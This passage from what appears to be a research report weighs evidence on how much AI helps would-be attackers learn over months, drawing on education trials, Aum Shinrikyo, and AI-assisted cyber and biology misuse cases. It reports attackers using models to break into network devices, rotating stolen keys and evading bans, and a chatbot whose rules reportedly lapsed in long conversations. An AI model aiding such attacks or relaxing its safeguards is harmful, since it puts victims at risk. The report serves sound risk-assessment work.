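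Researchers could separate the two by giving the same agent to novices and to people with several months of training, and by also running the agent alone. They would need a task that the agent sometimes fails. If the trained people did no better than the novices, an afternoon's trial would capture most of what that agent adds on such a task. If they did much better, short trials of novices would miss the part of the uplift that depends on learning.

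## Education experiments: what people learn from AI over weeks and months

How much an attacker would gain from months with an AI model depends partly on how well the model teaches. Uplift trials rarely measure this, but education researchers do. They let people learn with AI and then usually test them without it. Their participants are students and workers learning lawful subjects, so applying the results to attackers requires several assumptions.

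Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile to the 62nd.

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) studied 194 physics students at Harvard, who took one lesson from a purpose-built AI tutor and another in class. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey, who practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, a chatbot with guardrails, or neither. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an after-school English programme that the World Bank ran in Nigeria.

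Two of the other trials concern programming. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting taught beginners to write code (*AI Meets the Classroom*, 2024). In an Anthropic trial (published January 2026), 52 mostly junior software developers worked with an unfamiliar code library. Contractor and Reyes had 211 undergraduates study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026).

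| Trial | Time learning with AI | Comparison group | Result on a test soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | One lesson, typically 49 minutes | A 60-minute class | 0.63 standard deviations better |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Four 90-minute sessions | Textbook and notes | Grades 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded chatbot | Four 90-minute sessions | Textbook and notes | Little or no loss |
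| De Simone and colleagues | Up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks | No extra sessions | 0.24 standard deviations better in English |
| Lehmann and colleagues, laboratory | 45 minutes | The same lessons without AI | No significant difference |
| Anthropic | A 35-minute task | The same task without AI | 0.74 standard deviations worse |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | The same reading and the internet | 0.27 standard deviations better |

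In four of these trials, people typically learned with AI for less than an hour. Two of the four found gains, one found a loss and one had an unclear result, so study length can't be the main reason the findings differ. Differences in the comparison groups and in how people used the AI explain more of the variation.

### What the AI was competing with

The physics result is impressive because the AI lesson was compared with a well-taught class. Students started with a score of 2.75 and reached 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class. Many came close to the maximum score, so the AI lesson's true advantage may be larger than these scores show, perhaps 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations.

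An attacker studying alone would have neither such a class nor such a tutor. Kestin and colleagues gave the tutor step-by-step solutions because they didn't trust GPT-4 to produce them reliably, and they designed the platform to guide students through each problem in order. KQED reports that the tutor also had instructions to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

The comparison uses 142 tests from AI lessons and 174 from classes, so more students are missing from the AI side. If those who skipped the lesson at home were less diligent, the result overstates the tutor's effect. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) points out that students took the test right after the lesson, so the test could have missed weaknesses that appeared later.

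In Nigeria, pupils, typically aged 15, used Microsoft Copilot in pairs in school computer rooms. Teachers gave them an opening prompt and kept them on task. The pupils took the final test on paper. Those in the programme also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in their ordinary end-of-term exam, which covered material from the whole year.

But pupils in the comparison group got no extra sessions, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from Copilot and how much from up to 18 hours of supervised English. Half of the comparison group and 36% of the programme group missed the final test, but De Simone and colleagues still found a benefit when they made cautious assumptions about the missing pupils.

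Contractor and Reyes ran the trial that most resembles an uplift trial. Both groups had the internet and the same introductory reading, but only one could use ordinary AI tools. The group with AI access scored 6.7 percentage points higher, equal to about a third of one question on a five-question test. Only 68% of that group used AI. If access made no difference to the rest, those who used it gained about 0.4 standard deviations.

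### When the AI does the part that teaches

In the Turkish trial, the plain chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%, and the guarded one by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot did worse than those who had used only a textbook and notes. The guarded chatbot largely prevented this loss. It included teachers' input and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave hints instead of direct answers.

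A trial that counted only the practice problems would have found large uplift from both chatbots. Yet even the guarded chatbot more than doubled practice scores without raising exam scores. The contrast between the two chatbots is good evidence that their design matters, because the researchers decided which chatbot each group received. However, the experiment covered only a short period. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* puts the material at about 15% of one semester's curriculum.

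In Anthropic's experiment, some developers had an AI assistant that could write all the code for them. They finished about two minutes sooner than developers without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. On a quiz a few minutes later, they averaged 50%, while developers without AI averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the task, and Anthropic suspects that fixing those errors taught them this skill.

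Contractor and Reyes also used an ordinary chatbot, but their students learned more with it. A likely reason is that the AI took over a different part of the work. Students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and the test covered the topic they had read about. In the programming trial, the AI could take over practice of the skills that the quiz tested. Anthropic had also encouraged its participants to work as quickly as possible.

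A person learning over months can use a model to save time on unimportant work, such as formatting notes, without losing much. But if they have it diagnose every failed attempt, they miss practice they need and may never learn to diagnose failures themselves.

### Why some users learn and others don't

A chatbot can tailor explanations to what a learner has misunderstood, give immediate feedback and let the learner work at their own pace. Kestin and colleagues attribute most of their tutor's advantage to this kind of feedback. AI can also fit more practice into the same time. In the second of Lehmann and colleagues' laboratory experiments, AI users completed about 2.6 more exercises in 45 minutes, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

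People can complete an exercise without learning from it. In the first experiment, the laboratory's software accidentally blocked copying and pasting. When copying and pasting worked in the second experiment, the share of messages that asked the AI for a solution rose from 42% to 64%. In 42% of those requests, the person had not yet tried the exercise.

Among people who had completed the same number of exercises, each request for a solution was associated with 0.31 fewer correct answers on the 20-question final test, and each request for an explanation with 0.25 more. More practice and weaker understanding roughly cancelled out, which may be why Lehmann and colleagues found no overall effect.

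*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports that people solving logic puzzles also used AI more when it was easier to access, and that those who requested help did worse once the AI was no longer available. In Liu and colleagues' replication of their fraction experiment, people who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final unaided problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for the control group.

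Anthropic found a similar pattern among the developers in its study, though the groups were very small. Four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as developers without AI. The two highest scorers, who averaged 86%, had the AI write code and then asked it questions until they understood the result.

People chose these habits themselves, so more careful or capable learners may prefer to ask for explanations. Still, careful users in the fraction and coding trials mostly matched people without AI, so avoiding bad habits may prevent a loss of learning without producing any gain.

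Learners also need to judge how much they have understood. After accounting for actual progress, Lehmann and colleagues found that people with AI rated their learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale. Students in Contractor and Reyes's trial judged the benefit of AI fairly accurately once they had used it, so false confidence is a risk but not inevitable. But *Effect of Generative AI on Undergraduates' Learning Outcomes*, which combined 57 studies, found minimal effects on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's thinking, despite large average gains in other outcomes.

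### What happens after a week, a term or several years

A delayed test can show whether people remember what AI helped them learn. Contractor and Reyes tested their students again about a week later, without AI. The students who had used AI were still 5.1 percentage points ahead, about three-quarters of their original lead. This is encouraging evidence for AI as a teacher, but the test covered only the basics of one topic after a short delay.

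Few other studies last much longer. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program, only three of which lasted more than ten weeks. The average gain was 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47).

The effects behind the average also varied widely between studies. If true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Maier and colleagues estimated, AI would harm learning in about four settings out of ten. Seven of the studies banned AI in the final exam and three let the AI group use it, so the average mixes retained skill with assisted performance. Results differed significantly between these two kinds of study.

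The same review found that AI raised programmers' output by 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, but by only 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The gains in companies and open-source projects were not statistically significant. Maier and colleagues note that laboratory tasks are usually shorter and more structured. For the same reason, a short uplift trial could overstate how much a model helps with a long project, even if the person keeps access to the AI throughout.

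Broader reviews of AI in education report larger average gains, but many of the studies they combine are weak. *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes* reports an average gain of 0.57 standard deviations. Gains were larger in small samples (1.22) than in large ones (0.55), and larger on tests that researchers wrote themselves than on standardised tests.

Reviewers also disagree about whether duration matters. *ChatGPT's impact on student learning outcomes* (2026) found that it did across 35 experiments, while *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise* found no significant difference by duration across 52. Comparing short and long studies is a poor test of duration because longer studies often have different subjects, students and exams.

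De Simone and colleagues used their data to estimate the effect of a longer programme. Each session a pupil attended was associated with a gain of about 0.031 standard deviations, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. If that rate continued over a school year of 72 sessions, the total gain would be 2.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil above nearly 99% of the comparison group.

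The lottery for places makes the programme's average effect credible, but it doesn't show what happens after session 12. Pupils who attended more often may also have been more motivated. The learning-curve research described earlier suggests that gains often shrink eventually, and a straight line through a beginner's first sessions can't show when that will start. De Simone and colleagues say the first few days had little or no measurable effect, partly because pupils were still learning to use the technology. A trial that ended that week would have missed the later gain.

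In some longer trials, everyone has AI, so the results can show which kind of AI teaches better but not how much people would have learned without it. Contractor and Reyes mention a 12-week chess programme that compared tips the system gave automatically with tips players requested, and a high-school programming course that compared two versions of one AI tutor.

In a field study, Lehmann and colleagues followed 113 graduate students through programming courses of four or five weeks. The researchers could not see who used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each homework answer resembled answers that ChatGPT generated. They used ChatGPT outages, which interrupted access at unpredictable times, to help separate the effect of using ChatGPT from differences between students.

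They estimated that submitting an answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered the grade on each later question by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. An analysis without the outages gave 0.02. The losses cannot keep adding up at 0.06 per copied answer, because sixteen copied answers would reduce the average grade of 0.95 to zero. The drop is still notable because students could also use ChatGPT on the later questions. However, the estimate compares students whose later answers were equally similar to ChatGPT's, so it excludes any gain from copying again.

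*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) provides the closest evidence on people teaching themselves for years. It tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise and compete at programming, from 2018 to 2025. The study looked for patterns in their practice records that suggest AI use. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those linked to the teams of two elite international competitions.

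Among newer users who reached the university-level competition, those who shifted more towards AI-like practice even tended to perform better without AI. The study attributes this to the qualifying process, which it says filters out people who use AI as a substitute for practice. But users chose whether to practise with AI. Some may have turned to it because they had already stopped improving, and talented users may have improved however they practised.

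Companies that run AI models can't easily fill this gap with their usage records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that these records show how large numbers of people use AI but not whether they become more skilled, and that experiments can measure skill only in much smaller groups.

### Learning to work with the hands

Surgical training provides some evidence on physical skills, which need a different kind of feedback. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviewed three randomised trials with 281 medical students who had no surgical experience. In one trial, students had better performance scores with an AI tutor than with a human one. Another trial, with 124 students, found no significant difference.

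*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies and found that expert raters gave AI-taught students scores 0.20 points higher on average. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as low. AI-taught students also reported more mental effort unrelated to the skill itself.

These results show that software can coach hand movements, but the software was not always a chatbot. In one of the trials, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, the tutor based its feedback on measurements of students' performance in a surgical simulator. Still, 22 of the 23 students who used it said they would prefer to learn from a human expert as well. An attacker with an ordinary chatbot would have to describe a movement or photograph the result, and might not notice an important detail.

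### Applying the evidence to attackers

An attacker chooses the project and may work on it far longer than a student works on an assigned exercise. That should encourage deeper learning, but motivation alone doesn't prevent copying. Lehmann and colleagues paid participants one euro for every correct answer on a final test taken without AI, yet many still asked the AI for solutions during the lesson.

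An attacker may have even less reason to learn than those participants, because they want a working result. If copying an answer produces one, they lose nothing by copying. If the copied answer fails, they find out, while a student who copies a plausible essay may not realize it is flawed. An error can appear within seconds in programming, but in biology it may take days to appear and have several possible causes.

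Attackers who persist for months may also be more able than average. Contractor and Reyes found that students with better academic records tended to gain more from AI, and De Simone and colleagues found the same among Nigerian pupils. But general ability is different from knowledge of the field. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiments, people who started with less programming knowledge understood less when they had AI, while those who started with more benefited. A bright novice's lack of field knowledge could therefore offset the advantage of general ability.

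Average results may also mislead when a threat depends on a few people succeeding. If AI slowed most learners but helped a small, disciplined minority, it could lower the average and still increase the number of dangerous people. The Codeforces results are compatible with this, although they don't establish that AI caused the minority's success.

Attackers' lack of a teacher is a stronger reason to expect them to learn less than students do. In each trial that found a gain, someone had chosen suitable material, and in two, people had also prepared the AI's solutions or prompts. An attacker would have to decide what to study and in what order, then judge whether the model's lessons were correct. That judgement can matter a lot, as the wrong advice in the eight-week laboratory trial shows.

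Attackers could partly make up for this by asking a model to act as a tutor, set exercises and withhold answers. Anthropic notes that major AI services already offer learning modes. But learners can switch these modes off when they get frustrated, and asking a model for hints does not give it the checked solutions that Kestin and colleagues gave their tutor. In hazardous subjects, safeguards may also block the kind of explanations a physics student would receive.

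The most important difference is that most education trials remove the AI for the final test, while an attacker would normally keep it. The trials can therefore show weak learning without showing that an attacker would perform poorly. For the same reason, the poor exam results in Turkey would matter less than the higher practice scores students achieved with the AI.

Retained skill still matters when the AI is wrong. The developers in Anthropic's study lost the most on debugging, the skill a person needs to catch a model's mistakes. Retained skill also matters during manual work, where a test without AI is closer to the conditions an attacker would face. But tests of facts, fractions or code don't measure the relevant skill, and the surgical trials used equipment that an attacker would probably lack.

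### What effect sizes can and cannot predict

Education experiments can show that high scores with AI are a poor guide to how much someone has learned, and they can show which habits and designs improve learning. They cannot supply a multiplier for hazardous fields, because the consequences of a given gain in skill depend heavily on how difficult the task is.

Suppose skill follows a bell curve and AI raises everyone's skill by 0.27 standard deviations, the immediate gain in Contractor and Reyes's trial. The table shows how many people would reach the level a task requires.

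| Without AI | With AI | Percentage-point difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 11 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 8.5% | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.24% | 0.14 | 2.4 |

A loss of skill can have equally large consequences. If AI lowered skill by 0.74 standard deviations, as in Anthropic's trial, the share of people reaching the level in the middle row would fall from 5% to about 0.9%. This applies to people working without AI, and someone who kept using AI might still do better than before.

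Nobody knows which row best describes a particular attack, and a real project requires several skills that may not improve together. Comparing the gains with ordinary schooling doesn't help either. De Simone and colleagues equate their six-week gain with 1.5 to 2 years of normal progress, but that figure depends on how little pupils usually learn in a year, so it does not mean that six weeks with a chatbot can replace two years of laboratory training.

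The bottom row is also the least certain because it assumes that exceptional learners gain as much as everyone else. Contractor and Reyes found the largest gains in the middle of the range of scores and smaller ones at both ends. If the same happened in a hazardous field, AI would add fewer highly skilled people than the table shows.

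## Records of real attackers who learned over months

Volunteers in a study stop when it ends, but an attacker can continue for years. The most detailed records of such long efforts predate chatbots, so they provide a baseline for how far determined people get with time and money but no AI.

### Aum Shinrikyo's five years

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, had also spent years trying to make biological weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) studies the cult's chemical and biological weapons programmes with the help of key insiders. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises that study's findings on the biological programme. Bleek worked on the early stages of the study, so his account is not an independent check on it.

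The cult had far more resources than the novices in uplift trials. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

| Period | What the cult did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Made its first biological agent in bulk and tried to attack several sites | No known human casualties |
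| Late 1990 to 1992 | Dismantled its facilities after police arrested three leaders over a land purchase | The work apparently stopped |
| 1992 to 1993 | Started again with a second agent, then also returned to the first | No known human casualties |
| 1995 | Released sarin on the Tokyo subway | Deaths, followed by the arrest of its leaders |

The extra years gave the cult more attempts and a lot of material. Danzig and colleagues estimate that it produced 450 metric tons of liquid for its first agent alone. But it made poor use of the evidence that the liquid didn't work. It went ahead with its attacks even though mice had shown no ill effects in a test.

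Bleek thinks the most likely reason the cult failed is that it never obtained organisms that could do the harm it wanted. If so, its later work would have failed no matter how much its members practiced. Many AI users in the eight-week laboratory trial failed at cloning for a similar reason.

In the learning model's terms, the cult was permanently stuck, so an AI that got it past its first obstacle would have made a lasting difference. Advice alone probably would not have done this, because part of the obstacle was access. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because police could have traced the purchases. Bleek also expects that the cult would have failed at several later stages even with the right organisms.

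A model might even have reinforced the cult's mistakes. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Anthropic's evaluators found that when experts proposed an unworkable idea, the company's models often elaborated on it instead of suggesting an alternative. The cult had ignored its own failed test, so it would have been poor at judging such replies.

The cult did succeed with chemical weapons, which it developed alongside biological ones and eventually instead of them. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as explaining that biology needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", while appropriately trained people can follow a chemical recipe. This supports the view that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier in biology. But Bleek blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the work, so a more careful group might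 have got further in the same time.

Participants in uplift trials must do the task they are set, so they can't switch as the cult did when it turned to chemical weapons. A trial limited to biological tasks would have recorded years of failure while the group was becoming more dangerous. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

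### Larger programmes and the cost of secrecy

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that intangible factors, such as how an organisation shares specialised knowledge, held back small programmes like Aum's and South Africa's in the same way as large ones. In her later book of the same name, Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) describes weapons development as "difficult, protracted, and expensive" and says it rarely achieves the expected results, however much a government invests.

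The book's chapter on the American programme is subtitled "scientific progress, operational failure", and the one on the Soviet programme "failed integration". Both phrases suggest that people can master parts of a project over many years without combining them into something that works. Trials that test separate, simplified tasks leave out that difficulty. But "expected results" is a demanding standard for a state programme, and a terrorist group could fall far short of it and still kill people.

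Secrecy slows learning because members can't freely share what they know or ask outsiders for help. The cult lost more than a year after the arrests of 1990. A key member said the cult took the arrests as a sign that a police raid was coming. A chatbot could reduce this handicap by answering questions that a secret group would not dare ask a human expert, but the group would have to hide its purpose from the company that runs the model.

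Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has another reason for scepticism, which is that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. This is a strong objection when someone uses a model for a single afternoon. Over months, people can also discover bad advice from their results, if they understand them and are willing to change course. Aum's leaders had bad results for years and mostly responded by making more material or changing weapons.

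### Attackers who worked with AI for weeks

The AI cases come from companies that detected the attackers. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a criminal campaign that Amazon's security researchers uncovered. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including the other three cases in the table.

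| Attacker | Skill at the start | Period on record | What the AI supplied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking criminal or small group | Low to medium | 11 January to 18 February 2026 | Tools, plans and commands at every stage | Broke into more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries |
| Lone French-speaking political hacker | Not established | A month in spring 2026 | Attack software and a search engine for stolen personal data | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
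| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | One had been an intern at a security company | Total not given | Continuous research into software flaws, as well as intrusion tools | Targeted about 50 organisations and stole data from some |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Already expert in the hardware | Total not given | Work that would otherwise need software engineers | A field test that apparently failed, and no known working weapon |

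In an earlier Anthropic case, from 2025, criminals used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations in one month. ASIS International observes that their advantage came more from speed and scale than from knowledge. This distinction also helps in interpreting the later cases, because an attacker can achieve much more without becoming much more skilled.

The Russian-speaking criminals provide the best evidence of dependence on AI. They left their attack plans, notes and software on a server that anyone could open, so AWS could see their failures as well as their successes. The files also recorded their use of AI models from at least two companies, and no single AI company could have seen all of that use in its own records.

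The criminals succeeded by exploiting weak passwords and login pages exposed to the internet. They compromised an average of about 16 devices a day. But when a system differed from what the AI had planned for, they could not fix failed attacks or find another way in, and they usually moved on to an easier target. They recorded repeated failures of this kind in their notes.

After five weeks of such work, they therefore had many more victims but apparently little more skill. They may have been able to learn more, but with so many easy targets available, a criminal has no financial reason to spend a month learning to break into a difficult one. Someone who wants to attack a particular network or make a particular weapon has a stronger incentive to study each failure.

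One possible sign of learning is that the attack plans referred to academic research on AI agents for hacking, which suggested to AWS that the criminals were following that literature. The criminals may have been learning how to use the tool without learning much about the networks they attacked. But the AI generated the plans, so it might have added the references itself.

**The French-speaking hacker** achieved more depth, using Claude in a single session to develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw. The attack worked on at least four websites. Anthropic presents the campaign as an example of AI turning low-level activists into advanced attackers. But Anthropic doesn't say what this person could do before using Claude, so the campaign could equally show an experienced programmer working faster.

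That attack also happened so quickly that it probably didn't depend on the AI teaching the hacker. If the AI found and corrected the errors within one session, the hacker needed only enough skill to direct the work and recognise success. The hacker may have understood the method by the end, but no one tested whether they could repeat it without AI.

**The group with the students** improved over time in a more unusual way. Its AI agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions, so each session could continue from the last. They also collected knowledge about software flaws and used it in later searches. One line of this work identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

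The operation could therefore improve even if its human members learned nothing. Such a collection of files works like retained skill in some respects, but it can be copied to someone else. A trial that lasts a few hours is too short for the files to accumulate, and a final test without AI would not measure their value. Either design could understate the benefit of months of use.

**The engineers in Yemen** were in the situation most like Aum's, because they were building a physical weapon and had to learn from a failed test. Within hours of the failure, they returned to Claude to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic does not report whether they found out. Their quick return suggests they relied on the model for diagnosis, though experienced engineers also consult colleagues after a failed test.

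They had also built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude, so they could still use it after Anthropic closed their accounts and they lost Claude's advice. An attacker who loses access to a model can therefore keep some of the uplift as working software, whether or not they have retained any skill.

### Skill counts among banned accounts

To compare attackers with one another, Anthropic also examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to ITPro, the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

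Anthropic concludes that orchestration, roughly how well a person coordinates the AI's work, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. If so, months of practice would help attackers mainly by making them better at directing AI. Few uplift trials give people enough time to develop that ability.

However, the number of techniques a person used is weak evidence of their own skill, because it includes what the AI did. Two people could each use 16 techniques even if one understood them all and the other only typed a goal. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* also quotes Anthropic as saying it studied only banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. People who tried one thing and gave up probably left too little to assess. If most of them were unskilled, the unskilled attackers left in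 the study would look more capable than unskilled attackers as a whole.

Anthropic's broader claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" fits its own cases better than the AWS case, in which criminals used AI extensively and still failed against well-protected systems. The two companies studied different people, models and targets, so their findings can both be right. AI may let a beginner carry out a sophisticated attack on some targets but leave them unable to recover when an attack fails.

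### People who asked about biological weapons

The public evidence about biological misuse is thinner. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT about these subjects in the summer of 2025. OpenAI said that most of the questions were about poisons. It banned the users without notifying the authorities, but told the newspaper that it refers credible, real-world threats to the police.

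Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. That judgement does not establish whether the users could have carried out the instructions or found the same information elsewhere.

The answers were reportedly simple enough for someone at high-school level. Herald Business attributes this assessment to the outside experts, while Antena 3's Romanian summary of the *WSJ* attributes it to OpenAI employees. Either way, it is a prediction about what a beginner could do, and forecasters greatly overestimated what beginners would achieve in the eight-week laboratory trial.

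The published accounts also omit how long individual users kept asking. The "hundreds" could include both people who sent one alarming question and people who worked through a project for three months. Herald Business does report that ChatGPT could stop following its rules during long conversations. Persistent users could therefore get more answers, even if they learned nothing else by persisting.

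The users' intentions are also uncertain. One user asked about a poison and then said they planned to kill their parents, according to Antena 3. But the *Journal* could not tell whether the conversations were real attempts or tests of the system's limits, according to Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, another Romanian summary. If most users were testing the chatbot, counting them all as would-be attackers would greatly exaggerate the threat, but it would still be a mistake to ignore them all, since even one serious user could cause deaths.

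Anthropic's September report has more detail about a small number of professional scientists. One used Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages while planning research on bird flu. Claude helped with the literature, study design, data analysis and writing. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and that the uplift was limited, partly because its safeguards had confined the most sensitive work to its weakest models.

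In another case, a scientist used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on a different family of viruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. Weeks of messages can evidently provide less substantial help than an hour with a better model, so conversation length is a poor measure of uplift. But a grant application is only a plan, and neither record shows what the scientist could do in the laboratory afterwards.

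These people were already trained, and their work could also serve medicine or public health. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. The cases show that people working on dangerous viruses want access to AI and will evade restrictions to get it, but they are not evidence that months with a chatbot can teach a beginner to do such work.

Pearl cites a *New York Times* report that members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then practised extensively and used the motorcycles in an attack. The group improved over time, but much of the improvement may have come from practice. Pearl thinks a good motocross book would probably have served them equally well, but no one can check that without knowing how a similar group would have done with the book.

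### From cases to rates

AWS's single well-documented case is enough to show that people with modest skills and AI can break into hundreds of organisations' devices within weeks. It does not show that they needed AI, because the passwords were weak and scanning tools existed long before chatbots. Some of the same people might have succeeded more slowly without it.

AWS says that such a campaign would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team, and Anthropic says similar things about its cases. These are informed estimates by professional investigators, but neither company observed a comparable group working without AI, so neither could measure uplift.

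The success rate among known cases is also misleading, because investigators don't find successful and unsuccessful attackers at the same rate. In an invented example, 1,000 people spend months trying to acquire a harmful skill with AI and 100 succeed, so the true success rate is 10%.

| What determines who comes to light | Successful people found | Unsuccessful people found | Apparent success rate |
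|---|---|---|---|
| Success leaves victims, who raise the alarm | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 74% |
| Skill helps people hide | 5 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 3% |

Both effects probably exist, but nobody knows their relative size, so researchers can't correct the published cases for them. Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they "aren't typical misuse". An average success rate calculated from them would mostly reflect what the company considers notable.

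Even a perfectly accurate 10% success rate for people who used AI would not measure uplift, because the rate for similar people without AI might be 9% or only 1%. The records mostly omit people who tried without AI and failed, because they never appeared in an AI company's logs and gave the police little reason to look for them.

The same problem affects the older baseline. The authorities did not notice Aum's biological attacks in 1990. After neighbours complained about a later attack, police took samples but did not test them until after the sarin attack. If the cult had given up before 1995, its biological programme might have remained unknown. Other groups may have tried and quietly stopped, or learned more than anyone realises. Bleek counted two known non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax, far too few to estimate how often such projects fail.

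The records also don't reliably show how long attackers used AI. A company usually sees only the use of its own service, but attackers combine several. One researcher in China who built military targeting software with Claude also ran another model on a private network, where Anthropic could not see the work. Bans interrupt the record but may not end the use. The operator of one platform for virologists regained access to Claude within days of a ban.

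The French-speaking hacker used only access keys stolen from other customers and switched between them. A company that examined one key at a time could mistake a single persistent attacker for several who were each active only briefly. The longest and most careful efforts, which matter most for judging what an attacker could learn over months, may therefore be the hardest to recognise.

A broader count by Anthropic comes closer to a representative sample. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also serve harmful ends. The count gives some idea of how much legitimate work surrounds the worrying cases, but it covers only activity that Anthropic could link to those institutions. It also doesn't show how many of the people involved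 became more capable because they had AI, since it counts only projects.

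## Running longer trials and correcting short ones

Records of real attackers can't show how much people gain from using a model for months, because they leave out most of the people who worked without AI. A trial that lasted for months could measure this gain. Active Site ran an eight-week trial, which it describes as the longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology. In that trial, AI did not measurably raise the share of novices who completed the work.

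### Cost, staff and release schedules

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a METR post by a member of the trial team. Spread over 153 people and 156 hours, that is about $80 per participant-hour. The total is comparable to the cost of written biology benchmarks, which the post lists at about $0.4 million for one and $2.9 million for another.

Staff were harder to find than money. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, because they had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants before the first session. According to the METR post, the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of talent, especially people who can run the operations. Its author wants more such trials and the post advertises jobs at Active Site, which may have influenced this conclusion, but the staffing figure supports it.

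Long trials also don't fit companies' release schedules, which typically leave only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. Four new frontier models came out during Hong and colleagues' trial, and participants could use Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five of the 39 sessions. The team published the results six months after the final session.

METR's post proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check the benchmarks that companies run on every new model. If governments ever needed constant evidence, researchers could run a "continuous" trial that kept recruiting people as new models came out. Regular trials would keep the evidence on models up to date, but two eight-week trials a year would still reveal little about what one person learns in twelve months.

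### An older model or a shorter trial

A longer trial captures more learning, but its results are for an older AI. The learning model described earlier gives a rough idea of whether missing some of the learning or testing an older AI is the worse problem. The table uses the version of that model in which a better AI arrives at week 26, and compares AI users with people who have no AI.

| Trial | Percentage-point difference | Risk ratio |
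|---|---|---|
| One year with the old AI | 27 | 1.5 |
| Eight weeks with the new AI | 5 | 37 |
| What the attacker gains in a year by switching | 38 | 1.6 |

The year-long trial comes closer on both measures, although it tests an outdated AI. This result depends on the new AI being a faster version of the old one. RAND gave its intrusion challenges to a 2026 agent, which solved them all in under an hour. Another six months of watching people use 2025 chatbots would not have predicted that. A long trial is therefore more useful where people still have to do much of the work themselves, as in a laboratory.

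### What goes wrong over months

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the interview study described earlier, reports several problems that get worse as trials get longer.

**The model can change without notice.** One cybersecurity practitioner noticed that "the same exact model" had begun refusing more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Over three months, the practitioner said, researchers could end up "comparing apples and oranges". If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. Participants in the AI group no longer all receive the same treatment if the update reaches only some of them.

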